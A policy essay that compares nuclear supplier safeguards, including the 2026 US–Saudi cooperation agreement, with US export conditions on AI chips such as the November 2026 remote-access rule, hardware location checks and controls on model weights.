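Suppliers have made the Additional Protocol a condition only for their most sensitive exports. *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, by Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, describes how the 46 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group revised their guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing in the Netherlands in June 2011. A supplier should now authorise these exports only if the recipient has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Until then, the recipient may instead apply appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the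 IAEA, including a regional accounting arrangement approved by the IAEA's Board. That alternative suited Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's plants and had not accepted the protocol. For an ordinary power reactor, a comprehensive agreement is still enough.

### The US–Saudi agreement

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement that envisages building American AP1000 power reactors. The agreement meets the full-scope condition. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009, and that in 2024 it gave up a small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures for states with little nuclear activity. Saudi Arabia has refused to sign an Additional Protocol. Its officials have objected in the past that an Additional Protocol could give non-Muslims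 access to the kingdom's holy sites.

The two governments instead negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out. It copies several features of the Additional Protocol, according to the Arms Control Association. Saudi Arabia must describe the buildings where joint work takes place, report its nuclear imports from the United States and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. Inspectors can enter with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already at the site, and can take environmental samples. These rights apply only at "covered sites", where Saudi Arabia carries out activities under the agreement with the United States. If a visit does not settle a question, the parties agree to consult the IAEA about how to resolve it.

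The arrangement therefore combines a promise covering the whole country with stronger checks on part of the programme. The table compares what inspectors could do at different places in Saudi Arabia.

| Place | Comprehensive agreement alone | With the bilateral agreement | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor built with US cooperation | Routine inspection | Routine inspection and short-notice access to the site | Routine inspection and short-notice access to the site |
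| Reactor bought from another supplier | Routine inspection | Routine inspection | Routine inspection and short-notice access to the site |
| Centrifuge workshop with no nuclear material, outside US cooperation | No routine access | No routine access | Access on request |
| Uranium mine run by Saudi Arabia alone | No routine access | No routine access | Access on request |
| Suspected undeclared site | Special inspection only | Special inspection, or consultation with the IAEA | Access on request, or other means if the state cannot provide it |

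The agreement also leaves open whether Saudi Arabia will enrich uranium. Both governments would have to agree in writing after a two-year joint study. Enrichment could go up to 5%, or to just under 20% after a further study. The Arms Control Association cites press reports that the United States might build and run a "black box" plant, whose technology Saudi staff could not see. It also cites a report that Saudi Arabia could pursue its own programme after ten years if the study recommended against an American-built plant. Two side letters that may contain the details remain confidential.

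#### Arguments for and against

The administration's argument is commercial as well as strategic. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises exports and jobs along with high standards of nonproliferation. Scholars at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy make a more detailed case in *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, though their answers differ. One points out that the realistic alternative may be a Saudi programme supplied by China, Russia, France or South Korea, perhaps with less American influence over safety and safeguards. Another finds the published text more reassuring than the early reports because it contains core elements of the Additional Protocol and gives Washington an effective veto over enrichment.

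If Saudi Arabia buys only from suppliers that Washington has approved, nearly every declared plant will be a covered site, and the gap between the bilateral agreement and the Additional Protocol will shrink. It is not clear that Saudi Arabia will limit itself in this way. The agreement allows the two governments to add any supplier to the approved list. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) cites reporting that one side letter lets Saudi Arabia turn to foreign companies if they offer better terms.

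Even a completely exclusive deal would not cover a hidden plant, which is the problem that Iraq exposed. Critics consider this especially serious in Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince said in 2018 that the kingdom would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. The possible enrichment plant adds to the risk because most of the work needed to reach weapons grade is done by the time uranium reaches 20%. A state that diverted such material to a small secret plant could finish enriching it quickly. Inspectors would probably notice the diversion, but they would have no agreed right to search for the secret plant in advance.

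Supplying Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology also appears to contradict the 2011 rule, part of guidelines that the United States promoted, because Saudi Arabia has neither an Additional Protocol nor a regional accounting arrangement. Washington might argue that the bilateral agreement, once the IAEA's Board approves it, counts as one of the "appropriate safeguards agreements" that the rule accepts. That reading is strained, because the rule accepts them only while an Additional Protocol is pending, and Saudi Arabia has not agreed to sign one.

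Other buyers may ask for the same terms. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the country may seek changes if a neighbour gets a more permissive deal. Other exporters may also loosen their conditions. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, predicted that they would "cut deals with their friends" (CISAC, *Scott Sagan quoted for the New York Times*). One of the Columbia scholars is less worried, arguing that bilateral rules modelled on this text might improve on what some states accept today.

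On balance, the critics have the stronger case on safeguards. The bilateral agreement improves on a comprehensive agreement alone, but it adds more where the IAEA already has inspectors than where it has none. Whether the sale is still worthwhile depends on how likely Saudi Arabia would otherwise have been to buy its reactors elsewhere with no extra inspections.

#### Congressional review

Because Saudi Arabia has full-scope safeguards, Congress does not have to approve the agreement. The India agreement required an affirmative vote because it needed an exemption from the full-scope safeguards requirement. The Saudi agreement takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto. The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026, and Democratic senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution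 of disapproval on 15 October, according to *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, 2026).

On 1 December the two senators said they expected a vote within days. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) described the resolution as unlikely to win majorities in both chambers, which Republicans control until January. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, predicts that the agreement will come into force later in December. The incoming Democratic majorities could still try to make exports conditional on an Additional Protocol, as Congress once attached nonproliferation conditions to nuclear export licences for China. President Trump has said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the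 Abraham Accords and normalising relations with Israel, although the agreement contains no such term. The IAEA's Board of Governors must approve the bilateral safeguards agreement before any joint nuclear work can begin.

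## Conditions that follow the exported chip

Most American conditions on AI chips are item-specific, like the safeguards that nuclear suppliers required before 1992. Unlike an ordinary contract of sale, US export rules continue to apply to a chip they cover whoever holds it, so a second owner who wants to resell it or move it to another country may need a licence, just as the first exporter did.

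Such conditions can restrict where a chip is, who owns it, who rents it and what they use it for. The rule that BIS put into force on 19 November 2026 combines all four. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. This requirement depends on ownership as well as location, because companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule's main provision restricts renting, with an exception for one use.

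### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until that rule, renting was largely unregulated. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* gives the example of Megaspeed, which built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was mapping these rentals by August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention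 to them.

The new provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence for the chip, not for the rental service. Renting triggers the requirement once a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and the other restricted countries. The requirement covers re-exports and transfers within a country as well as exports. It applies only to someone who knows of that use, but in US export law knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS reviews applications case by case.

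Because the condition concerns use, it can apply long after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, buys 5,000 chips in 2027 for local customers and begins renting 1,000 of them to a Beijing company in 2028. US rules treat a change of use within one country as a transfer, so the operator then needs a licence even though no chip has moved. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds whether or not the operator took part in the original sale. The condition also applies to a chip inside foreign equipment, such as an Nvidia chip in a Taiwanese server. Foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled US content normally fall outside the regulations, but section 744.24 has no such allowance.

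Because linked sites count as one data centre, an operator cannot escape the rule by keeping each of several connected buildings under the threshold. The rule does less to restrict a customer who rents from many unrelated operators. A company that took 300 of Nvidia's B200 chips at each of ten separate sites would have nine times the threshold in total, though no single site would exceed it. The company would need connections between the sites to train one model across all ten, and those connections might make the sites count as linked. It could run a finished model without them, since each site can answer users by itself.

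#### Recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption depends only on how the chips are used, which is hard to check. Recommender systems and language models run on the same chips, and an operator that rents out whole machines may not see what its customers do with them.

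ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, shows the difficulty because it runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains language models. Its Singapore subsidiary Spring had access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through the British cloud company Nscale, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Spring supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, yet Nscale did not directly mention ByteDance in its filings for an American share listing. Nscale would now have to trace Spring to its parent and then find out what the chips are for, because it needs no licence if the chips are used to rank videos.

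#### Existing services

Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Because the threat is to future supply, it should work well against a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but less well against an operator that can keep using its existing chips. Morrison Foerster also regard some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable, and an operator that relied on the 2009 opinion would have a reasonable case.

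#### Data centres in the United States

Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover a chip that never leaves the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. Congress could close this gap by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. The act would give the Commerce Department authority over remote access.

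The rule has already changed what companies do. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused related loans. Long-term enforcement is less certain. BIS, which has to enforce the rule, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, took this to mean that Commerce, BIS's own department, had resisted the rule to the end.

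### How many chips 12 million TPP represents

A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, using whichever number format gives the highest result. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre can rent out 757 H100s to Chinese companies without crossing it. The table repeats the calculation for newer Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's advertised speeds.

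| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP | Most chips without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 | 85 |

Nvidia sells its newer chips in racks of 72. Two racks of Blackwell Ultra chips stay below the threshold, but three exceed it. Only one rack of Rubin chips can stay below the threshold. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway total 72 million TPP, six times the threshold.

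A Chinese company just below the threshold of 12 million TPP could perform about 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Over 90 days, that comes to 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed, or about 2 × 10²⁴ at 35% of full speed, which is realistic for a large training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100, so its cluster had 2.7 times the compute that the rule now allows. At the 35% rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations, which American regulators have used as a marker for the most powerful models, would take about 12 years. The threshold is therefore strict for training at a single site but looser for running models, since a few hundred modern chips can serve a great many users.

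Nvidia has reportedly set its own condition, telling cloud companies outside China to earn at least 51% of their revenue from non-Chinese customers (Udinmwen 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Nscale would have failed this test based on its 2025 revenue. Revenue share is a poor measure of how much compute Chinese customers use. A company with 100,000 B200s could rent 40,000 of them to Chinese customers and probably pass, although those chips would total 120 times the government's threshold.

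### Chips from other suppliers

Suppose a data centre rents 300 Nvidia B200s and 200 Huawei Ascend 910Cs to a Chinese company. The B200s total 10.8 million TPP, and the Huawei chips, at roughly 12,800 each, add about 2.6 million. The site is over the threshold only if the Huawei chips count too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not clearly settled which reading is right. Its threshold covers the computing power a data centre provides to the companies concerned, which on a plain reading would include every chip in the building. But BIS also describes the rule's purpose as controlling "computing power, based on U.S. technology", which favours counting only chips subject to US rules. The second reading seems better, because a threshold meant to limit access to American technology does not obviously need to count other chips. Companies can ask BIS to clarify this in comments on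 the rule, which are due by 19 January 2027.

The question matters less than it seems, for two reasons. First, very few advanced chips are wholly outside US rules. The foreign direct product rule covers chips that TSMC makes with American tools for customers anywhere, and BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in breach of US controls. Second, even if Huawei chips count towards the threshold, the rule does not restrict them directly. They can only push a data centre over the threshold, after which it needs a licence for its American chips. An operator with 10,000 Huawei chips and no others would not need a licence unless BIS treated the Huawei chips themselves as controlled.

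### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

The January rule covers chips that go to China itself. It allows case-by-case review of chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory. The H200 qualifies, at 15,832 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the B200 does not. BIS attached conditions to the change, which fall into two groups according to when someone would have to check them.

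| Condition | When it matters | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| American customers do not wait longer because of the sale | Before shipment | Exporter |
| China receives at most half as much compute from the product as US customers do | Before shipment | Exporter |
| The chips perform as the licence describes | Before shipment | Testing laboratory in the US |
| The buyer has adequate security procedures | After delivery | Buyer |
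| The buyer screens its remote users | After delivery | Buyer |
| Nobody uses the chips for military or intelligence purposes | After delivery | Buyer and its customers |

The first group is fairly easy to enforce. An independent laboratory can measure whether a chip is an H200 or a faster chip mislabeled as one. Testing also brings chips made in Taiwan through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them. BIS can compare Nvidia's sales records with its certificates, and an exporter that lies risks criminal penalties.

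Critics of the rule say the second group of conditions cannot be enforced, and they are largely right. The exporter has to certify what a Chinese company will do with the chips for years afterwards, relying on that company's own assurances. Nvidia has no inspectors to check those assurances, and it earns money from the sale. BIS officials can visit a buyer in China only with the Chinese government's consent, and that government has its own interest in what they find. Even an excellent security plan may fail to stop a data centre from giving a military laboratory an account under another name.

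Defenders of the rule can argue that no export licence has ever offered certainty, and that BIS can stop further sales if it catches a buyer cheating. That threat is a real deterrent for large Chinese internet companies, which also want next year's chips, but it depends on BIS detecting the cheating, and the rule does little to help with that. H200 buyers in China face no routine comparable to the IAEA's inspections, in which inspectors count the fuel in a supplied reactor.

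### Conditions built into the hardware

Engineers have proposed building some of the checking into the chip. The proposals differ in which condition they could enforce and how close they are to being used.

The most developed of these conditions is the location check, which measures how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 km there and back, so the chip is within 200 km. Beijing is about 4,500 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip appear further away, but cannot speed it up. The remaining way to cheat is to extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies and copy it to a machine near the server.

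Nvidia's data-centre chips already contain such keys, which suggests that software could add location checks to many chips now in use. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built such a feature for customers who chose to install it. Smugglers will not install an optional feature, so it does little to stop them. Smuggling is a large problem. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to a million chips.

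A mandatory location check would catch many smuggled chips, if only because they would stop responding. It would not detect rentals, because a chip can be in Johor, as its owner reports, and still run workloads around the clock for a customer in Beijing.

Limits on linking chips together are meant to restrict how the chips are used. In one proposal, a chip would exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of others, perhaps a few hundred, and slowly with everything else. The group could run models, but combining many groups for a very large training run would work poorly. American rules once included a cruder limit, on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed the links between its H800 chips to comply with the 2022 controls, but DeepSeek still trained V3 on H800s by writing software that coped with the slower links. A limit on group size would be harder to work around than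 a modest cut in speed, but DeepSeek's success is a reason for caution. Nobody sells AI chips with a group-size limit yet.

The third idea is usage reports. A chip could count the operations it performs and sign the total, or it could slow down unless its owner regularly obtained a new licence code. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers unlock by paying for a software licence. Data-centre software also records how busy each chip is and how much power it draws. A usage report would show that 5,000 chips had run at full capacity for two months, but not whether they had trained a language model or a weather model, unless the chips also recorded which programs they ran. Owners would object to that far more strongly.

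Neither the January nor the November rule requires any of these features. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips within 180 days of enactment, but it has not become law. The two bills that Nanos and colleagues single out as next in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act and the MATCH Act, have other purposes. The MATCH Act is meant to align allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones.

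### What counts as made with the chip

Item-specific nuclear safeguards cover the plutonium a supplied reactor produces and the material later reactors produce from that plutonium. A condition on chips needs an equivalent rule for what the chips produce, most obviously trained models. A model's weights hold most of the value of a long training run and remain useful after the chips are scrapped.

The United States had a rule of this kind for a time, at least on paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, added a control on the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered certain models that foreign companies trained abroad on American-controlled chips, a condition similar to the nuclear rule for plutonium. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce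 expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) listed the control on weights among the main changes for exporters.

The November 2026 rule removed the control on model weights as such, but advanced chips remain controlled. If a Malaysian company used 5,000 imported B200s to train a model for a Chinese client, section 744.24 would apply, because it covers compute provided "to or for" Chinese companies. If the company trained the model for itself and then sold a copy to the same client, the section probably would not apply. The January rule still places a condition on weights that remote users train on chips in China, but that condition binds only the parties to chip sales under that rule.

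If an exporter wanted to restore the control as a supply condition, its first problem would be that model weights can be copied. Plutonium is scarce and measurable, and if 2 kg goes missing, the stock is 2 kg short. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. Someone with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in under 15 minutes, and an inventory would not reveal the theft because the original remains intact. A condition can still forbid the transfer of any copy, but inspectors could not check compliance by accounting. They would have to rely on security at the places that hold the weights and on recognising the model when it turned up elsewhere.

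#### Models trained on mixed hardware

The rule would also have to deal with models trained partly on imported chips and partly on domestic ones. A test like the IAEA's 30% test for mixed fuel would apply the condition to the whole model if imported chips did at least 30% of the training operations, and otherwise to part or none of it. But controlling a fraction of a model makes little sense, and the number of operations is a poor measure of value. A developer might spend 4 × 10²⁵ operations on Huawei chips teaching a model to predict text, then 10²⁵ on H200s training it to solve hard problems by trial and error. The imported share would be 20%, below the threshold, even though the second stage may account for most of the model's usefulness. It would be simpler to cover any model that imported chips helped to train. Developers could still avoid the condition by keeping those chips out of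 their best training runs, and the exporter might be content with that.

#### Distilled models

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which gives the new model much of the older one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Suppose a company trains a large model on H200s, has it answer millions of questions, and then uses those answers to train a second model on Huawei chips. The second model was not trained on any imported chips, but the condition should cover it by the same logic that brings later generations of plutonium under safeguards.

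Distillation is hard to prove. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through fraudulent accounts. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens (word fragments), the total would be 16 billion tokens, about 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Such a small share of the training data can matter a great deal and is easy to hide. Anthropic could detect the collection because the requests came to its own servers, but a company distilling its own model leaves no such record outside its premises. A strict rule would also cover too much, since AI-written text is common online and nearly every new model learns from some of it. A workable rule would have to cover only deliberate distillation, so enforcing it would depend on finding out what developers intended.

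#### Research results and chip designs

Much of the compute in a data centre goes into running models, which leaves no lasting product comparable to plutonium. The output is more like the electricity from a reactor, which nobody safeguards. But it can include program code, research results or part of a chip design. If a model trained on H200s helps Huawei's engineers design a better processor, a condition that followed every product would cover the processor, then the models trained on it, and so on without end.

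Nuclear suppliers took a step in this direction in 1978, when they asked for safeguards on plants built with certain transferred technology. A blueprint for an enrichment plant has an identifiable source, but when engineers design a chip using an AI model alongside ordinary design software and their own experience, neither they nor an exporter could establish how much the model contributed.

The condition should probably extend no further than the model itself, its copies and modified versions, and distilled models where there is direct evidence of distillation. Each further step is harder to prove and brings the condition closer to covering the recipient's whole AI programme, which an exporter could ask for openly. Chip designs are more practical to control at the factory, since designers still need one to make their chips. The November rule makes it harder for designers based in countries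 that need a licence for AI chips to have advanced processors made at foundries such as TSMC, whether a person or an AI model produced the design.

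## Conditions that reach a recipient's other compute

An exporter can reach chips it did not sell by setting terms for everything the buying company owns, deterring people from using a rival's chips, or asking the buyer's government for commitments on behalf of the whole country. American officials have written company-wide terms and a warning against using Chinese chips, and in early 2026 they drafted a rule that would have required assurances from buyers' governments.

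### Company-wide terms in the Diffusion Rule

BIS wrote its most detailed company-wide conditions into the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule imposed a quota on chip imports for most countries outside a group of 18 close partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. BIS (2025) set the quota at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s, and offered to raise it by up to 100% for governments that gave security assurances. A company that wanted to build at larger scale could apply to become a validated end user, a buyer that BIS approves in advance and that needs no separate licence for each shipment.

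Companies from the United States and the partner group could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. Other companies could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time and required an arrangement between their own government and the US government. Their ceiling in each country rose from 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to about 5.1 billion TPP (320,000 H100s) in 2027.

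The country quotas counted only chips that BIS had licensed, so domestically made chips did not use them up. Many of the terms for validated end users were broader, applying to everything that the company, its parent and its subsidiaries owned or did.

#### Where a company could put its chips

A company with universal status could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power in countries outside the United States and the partner group, and no more than 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. BIS measured the total as the combined TPP of all advanced chips the corporate group owned. The text set a performance threshold for these chips but did not limit them by manufacturer.

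Suppose an American cloud company owns computing power equivalent to a million H100s, with 600,000 of that from Nvidia chips and 400,000 from chips of its own design. The table compares the limits with what they would have been if BIS had counted only the Nvidia chips.

| Limit on chips | Counting all 1,000,000 | Counting only the 600,000 from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States (50%) | 500,000 | 300,000 |
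| Outside the United States and the partner group (25%) | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| In any one country outside that group (7%) | 70,000 | 42,000 |

Counting the company's own chips raised every limit. If it kept all 400,000 of them at home, it could send 250,000 Nvidia chips outside the partner group instead of 150,000. But its own chips also counted against the limits if it moved them abroad. With 70,000 of them in India, it could not have installed any Nvidia chips there. BIS wanted most of each company's compute to stay in the United States and partner countries, so ignoring 40% of this company's total would have made little sense.

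A validated end user also had to show that it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on advanced chips from companies based in China or another embargoed country.

#### Where a company could train

The restriction on training came closest to a full-scope condition. Validated end users needed BIS's permission to train a model above the rule's threshold, "in whole or in part", outside the partner group. The threshold started at 10²⁶ operations and would have risen as developers published more capable models. The restriction applied to training on any hardware, so a company that trained such a model without permission would have broken it even by using its own processors instead of Nvidia's.

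The words "in whole or in part" also covered a model that moves between machines, the case that BIS left open in its January 2026 rule on H200 sales, so any stage of training in the wrong country was a breach. BIS exempted fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, if it used no more than 25% of the operations in the original run. A company could therefore have used up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations in Brazil to adapt a model it had trained with 2 × 10²⁶ in Texas. It could also have run finished models for customers in Brazil.

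So that BIS could check compliance with these conditions, each validated end user had to file a report twice a year listing the chips at each of its facilities and any it had lost, moved or resold. BIS could also audit the records and the sites. This resembles the accounting that states must give the IAEA, except that here companies had to give it to a foreign government.

The terms bound only companies that applied. Since the main penalty was losing the status, they would have put the most pressure on companies that needed a steady supply of American chips. In early 2025 that included almost every leading AI developer outside China, so agreements with a few companies could have covered most of the largest training runs. The terms would not have covered a state laboratory, or a company that trained only on domestically made chips and had no reason to apply.

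#### Rescission

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether that announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that it was, but that the planned rescission of the Diffusion Rule was not yet ripe for review. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) is dated 12 May, when the Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The rescission in November kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and, as Morrison Foerster point out, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

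### G42's promise to drop Huawei

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that had worked with Huawei, made a company-wide commitment before BIS wrote one into a rule. In December 2023, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company four months later.

G42's promise covers all of the company's equipment. It requires G42 to have no chips from other suppliers, rather than regulating how G42 uses them. If G42 keeps the promise, any condition on its American chips covers all of its compute, so an item-specific rule gives the exporter company-wide coverage.

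This works for G42 because the United Arab Emirates does not make AI chips, but it would work less well in a country that does. In the imaginary country with 600,000 imported and 400,000 home-made chips, importing companies own 200,000 of the home-made ones. A company-wide condition on training would cover those too, bringing the total to 800,000 chips. If the exporter instead told importers to give up home-made chips, the importers could sell the 200,000 to companies and laboratories that import nothing. The exporter's conditions would then cover only 600,000 chips, and the country would have as much compute as before. Exclusivity keeps a rival's chips away from American ones, but it is a poor way to regulate how a country uses its own chips.

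#### The approvals of November 2025 and July 2026

In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 and Humain, an AI company in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At 60,000 TPP a chip, that is 2.1 billion TPP per company, equivalent to about 133,000 H100s. Each approval was larger than the Diffusion Rule's quota for a whole country, even after the maximum increase for government assurances. Each was also a third more than the rule would have let a company with national status install in one country by the end of 2025.

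Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The announcement did not list these requirements or mention chips from other suppliers. BIS was still discussing the requirements with the companies.

By July 2026 the United States had gone further and stopped requiring licences for advanced chips bought by the UAE government and approved companies, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. Access depends on approval, as it did for validated end users, so the United States could use that approval to enforce company-wide terms. But without individual licences, BIS has fewer opportunities to add new terms or review a purchase before the chips arrive.

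### The foreign direct product rule and Huawei's Ascend chips

The United States has dealt with Huawei's chips mainly by claiming that American law already covers them. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip is covered if its makers used certain American design software, or used factory equipment that is itself a product of American technology.

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) applies this reasoning to advanced Chinese chips and names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. If the chips are subject to US rules, Huawei probably needed a licence to send its design files to a factory, and the factory needed one to send the finished chips back. Involving certain companies on the Entity List, a US blacklist, could require another licence. BIS concluded that the makers had probably broken the law unless someone had obtained these licences.

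General Prohibition 10 also applies to the user. It forbids anyone to buy, use, store, finance or service an item subject to US export rules while knowing that someone has broken those rules in connection with it. Awareness of a high probability that a violation has occurred counts as knowledge, so by publishing the guidance BIS made it hard for any company to plead ignorance. The penalties include prison, fines and loss of the right to receive American exports. BIS made an exception for those who obtain a chip solely to analyse or test it.

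Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, traces the method to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. BIS had mostly applied General Prohibition 10 to companies that reported their own illegal exports. In 2022 it published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in breach of US controls, so anyone who refuelled or repaired one was on notice. The list identified particular aircraft and flights, whereas the Ascend guidance presumes a violation for every chip of a given kind. A buyer can in principle rebut the presumption by showing that the makers had licences.

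#### How far the guidance reaches

BIS first described the guidance in stronger terms than the document uses. Its original announcement on 13 May said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025). The guidance says that using them "risks violating" the rules. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS replaced the press release within days. The new version dropped "anywhere in the world" and said BIS was alerting industry to the risks of using the chips.

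The change affected the tone more than the law. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* treats the guidance as effectively a ban that applies to both Americans and foreigners, with no licence exception available. BIS officials have also read the guidance broadly in meetings with industry. According to Lichtenbaum, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, they consider supplying a part that someone else will build into a server with an Ascend chip, or updating software that supports the chip, a potential breach. He finds the legal basis for this reading unclear, since a company that sells a power supply is arguably not using or servicing the processor next to it.

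The guidance still has force in December 2026. It interprets existing regulations, so it did not depend on the Diffusion Rule surviving. The November rule kept the part of the foreign direct product rule that most of the argument relies on. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips are not on the list, but BIS calls the list illustrative and applies the presumption to any Chinese chip above the performance threshold.

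How much it deters a company depends on what the company could lose. A cloud provider that buys Nvidia chips and borrows from American banks has good reason to avoid Huawei. It barely deters Huawei itself, or a Chinese laboratory that can no longer buy American goods.

Malaysia may soon test the guidance. According to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), it was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, identifies the chip as the 910C and adds that no government had yet publicly defied the guidance. Malaysia had signed nothing at that point. Prosecuting a friendly state's officials for running a data centre would be awkward, so Washington would more likely restrict Malaysia's supply of Nvidia chips. The November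 rule already requires a licence for most of those exports.

#### Why this is not a full-scope condition

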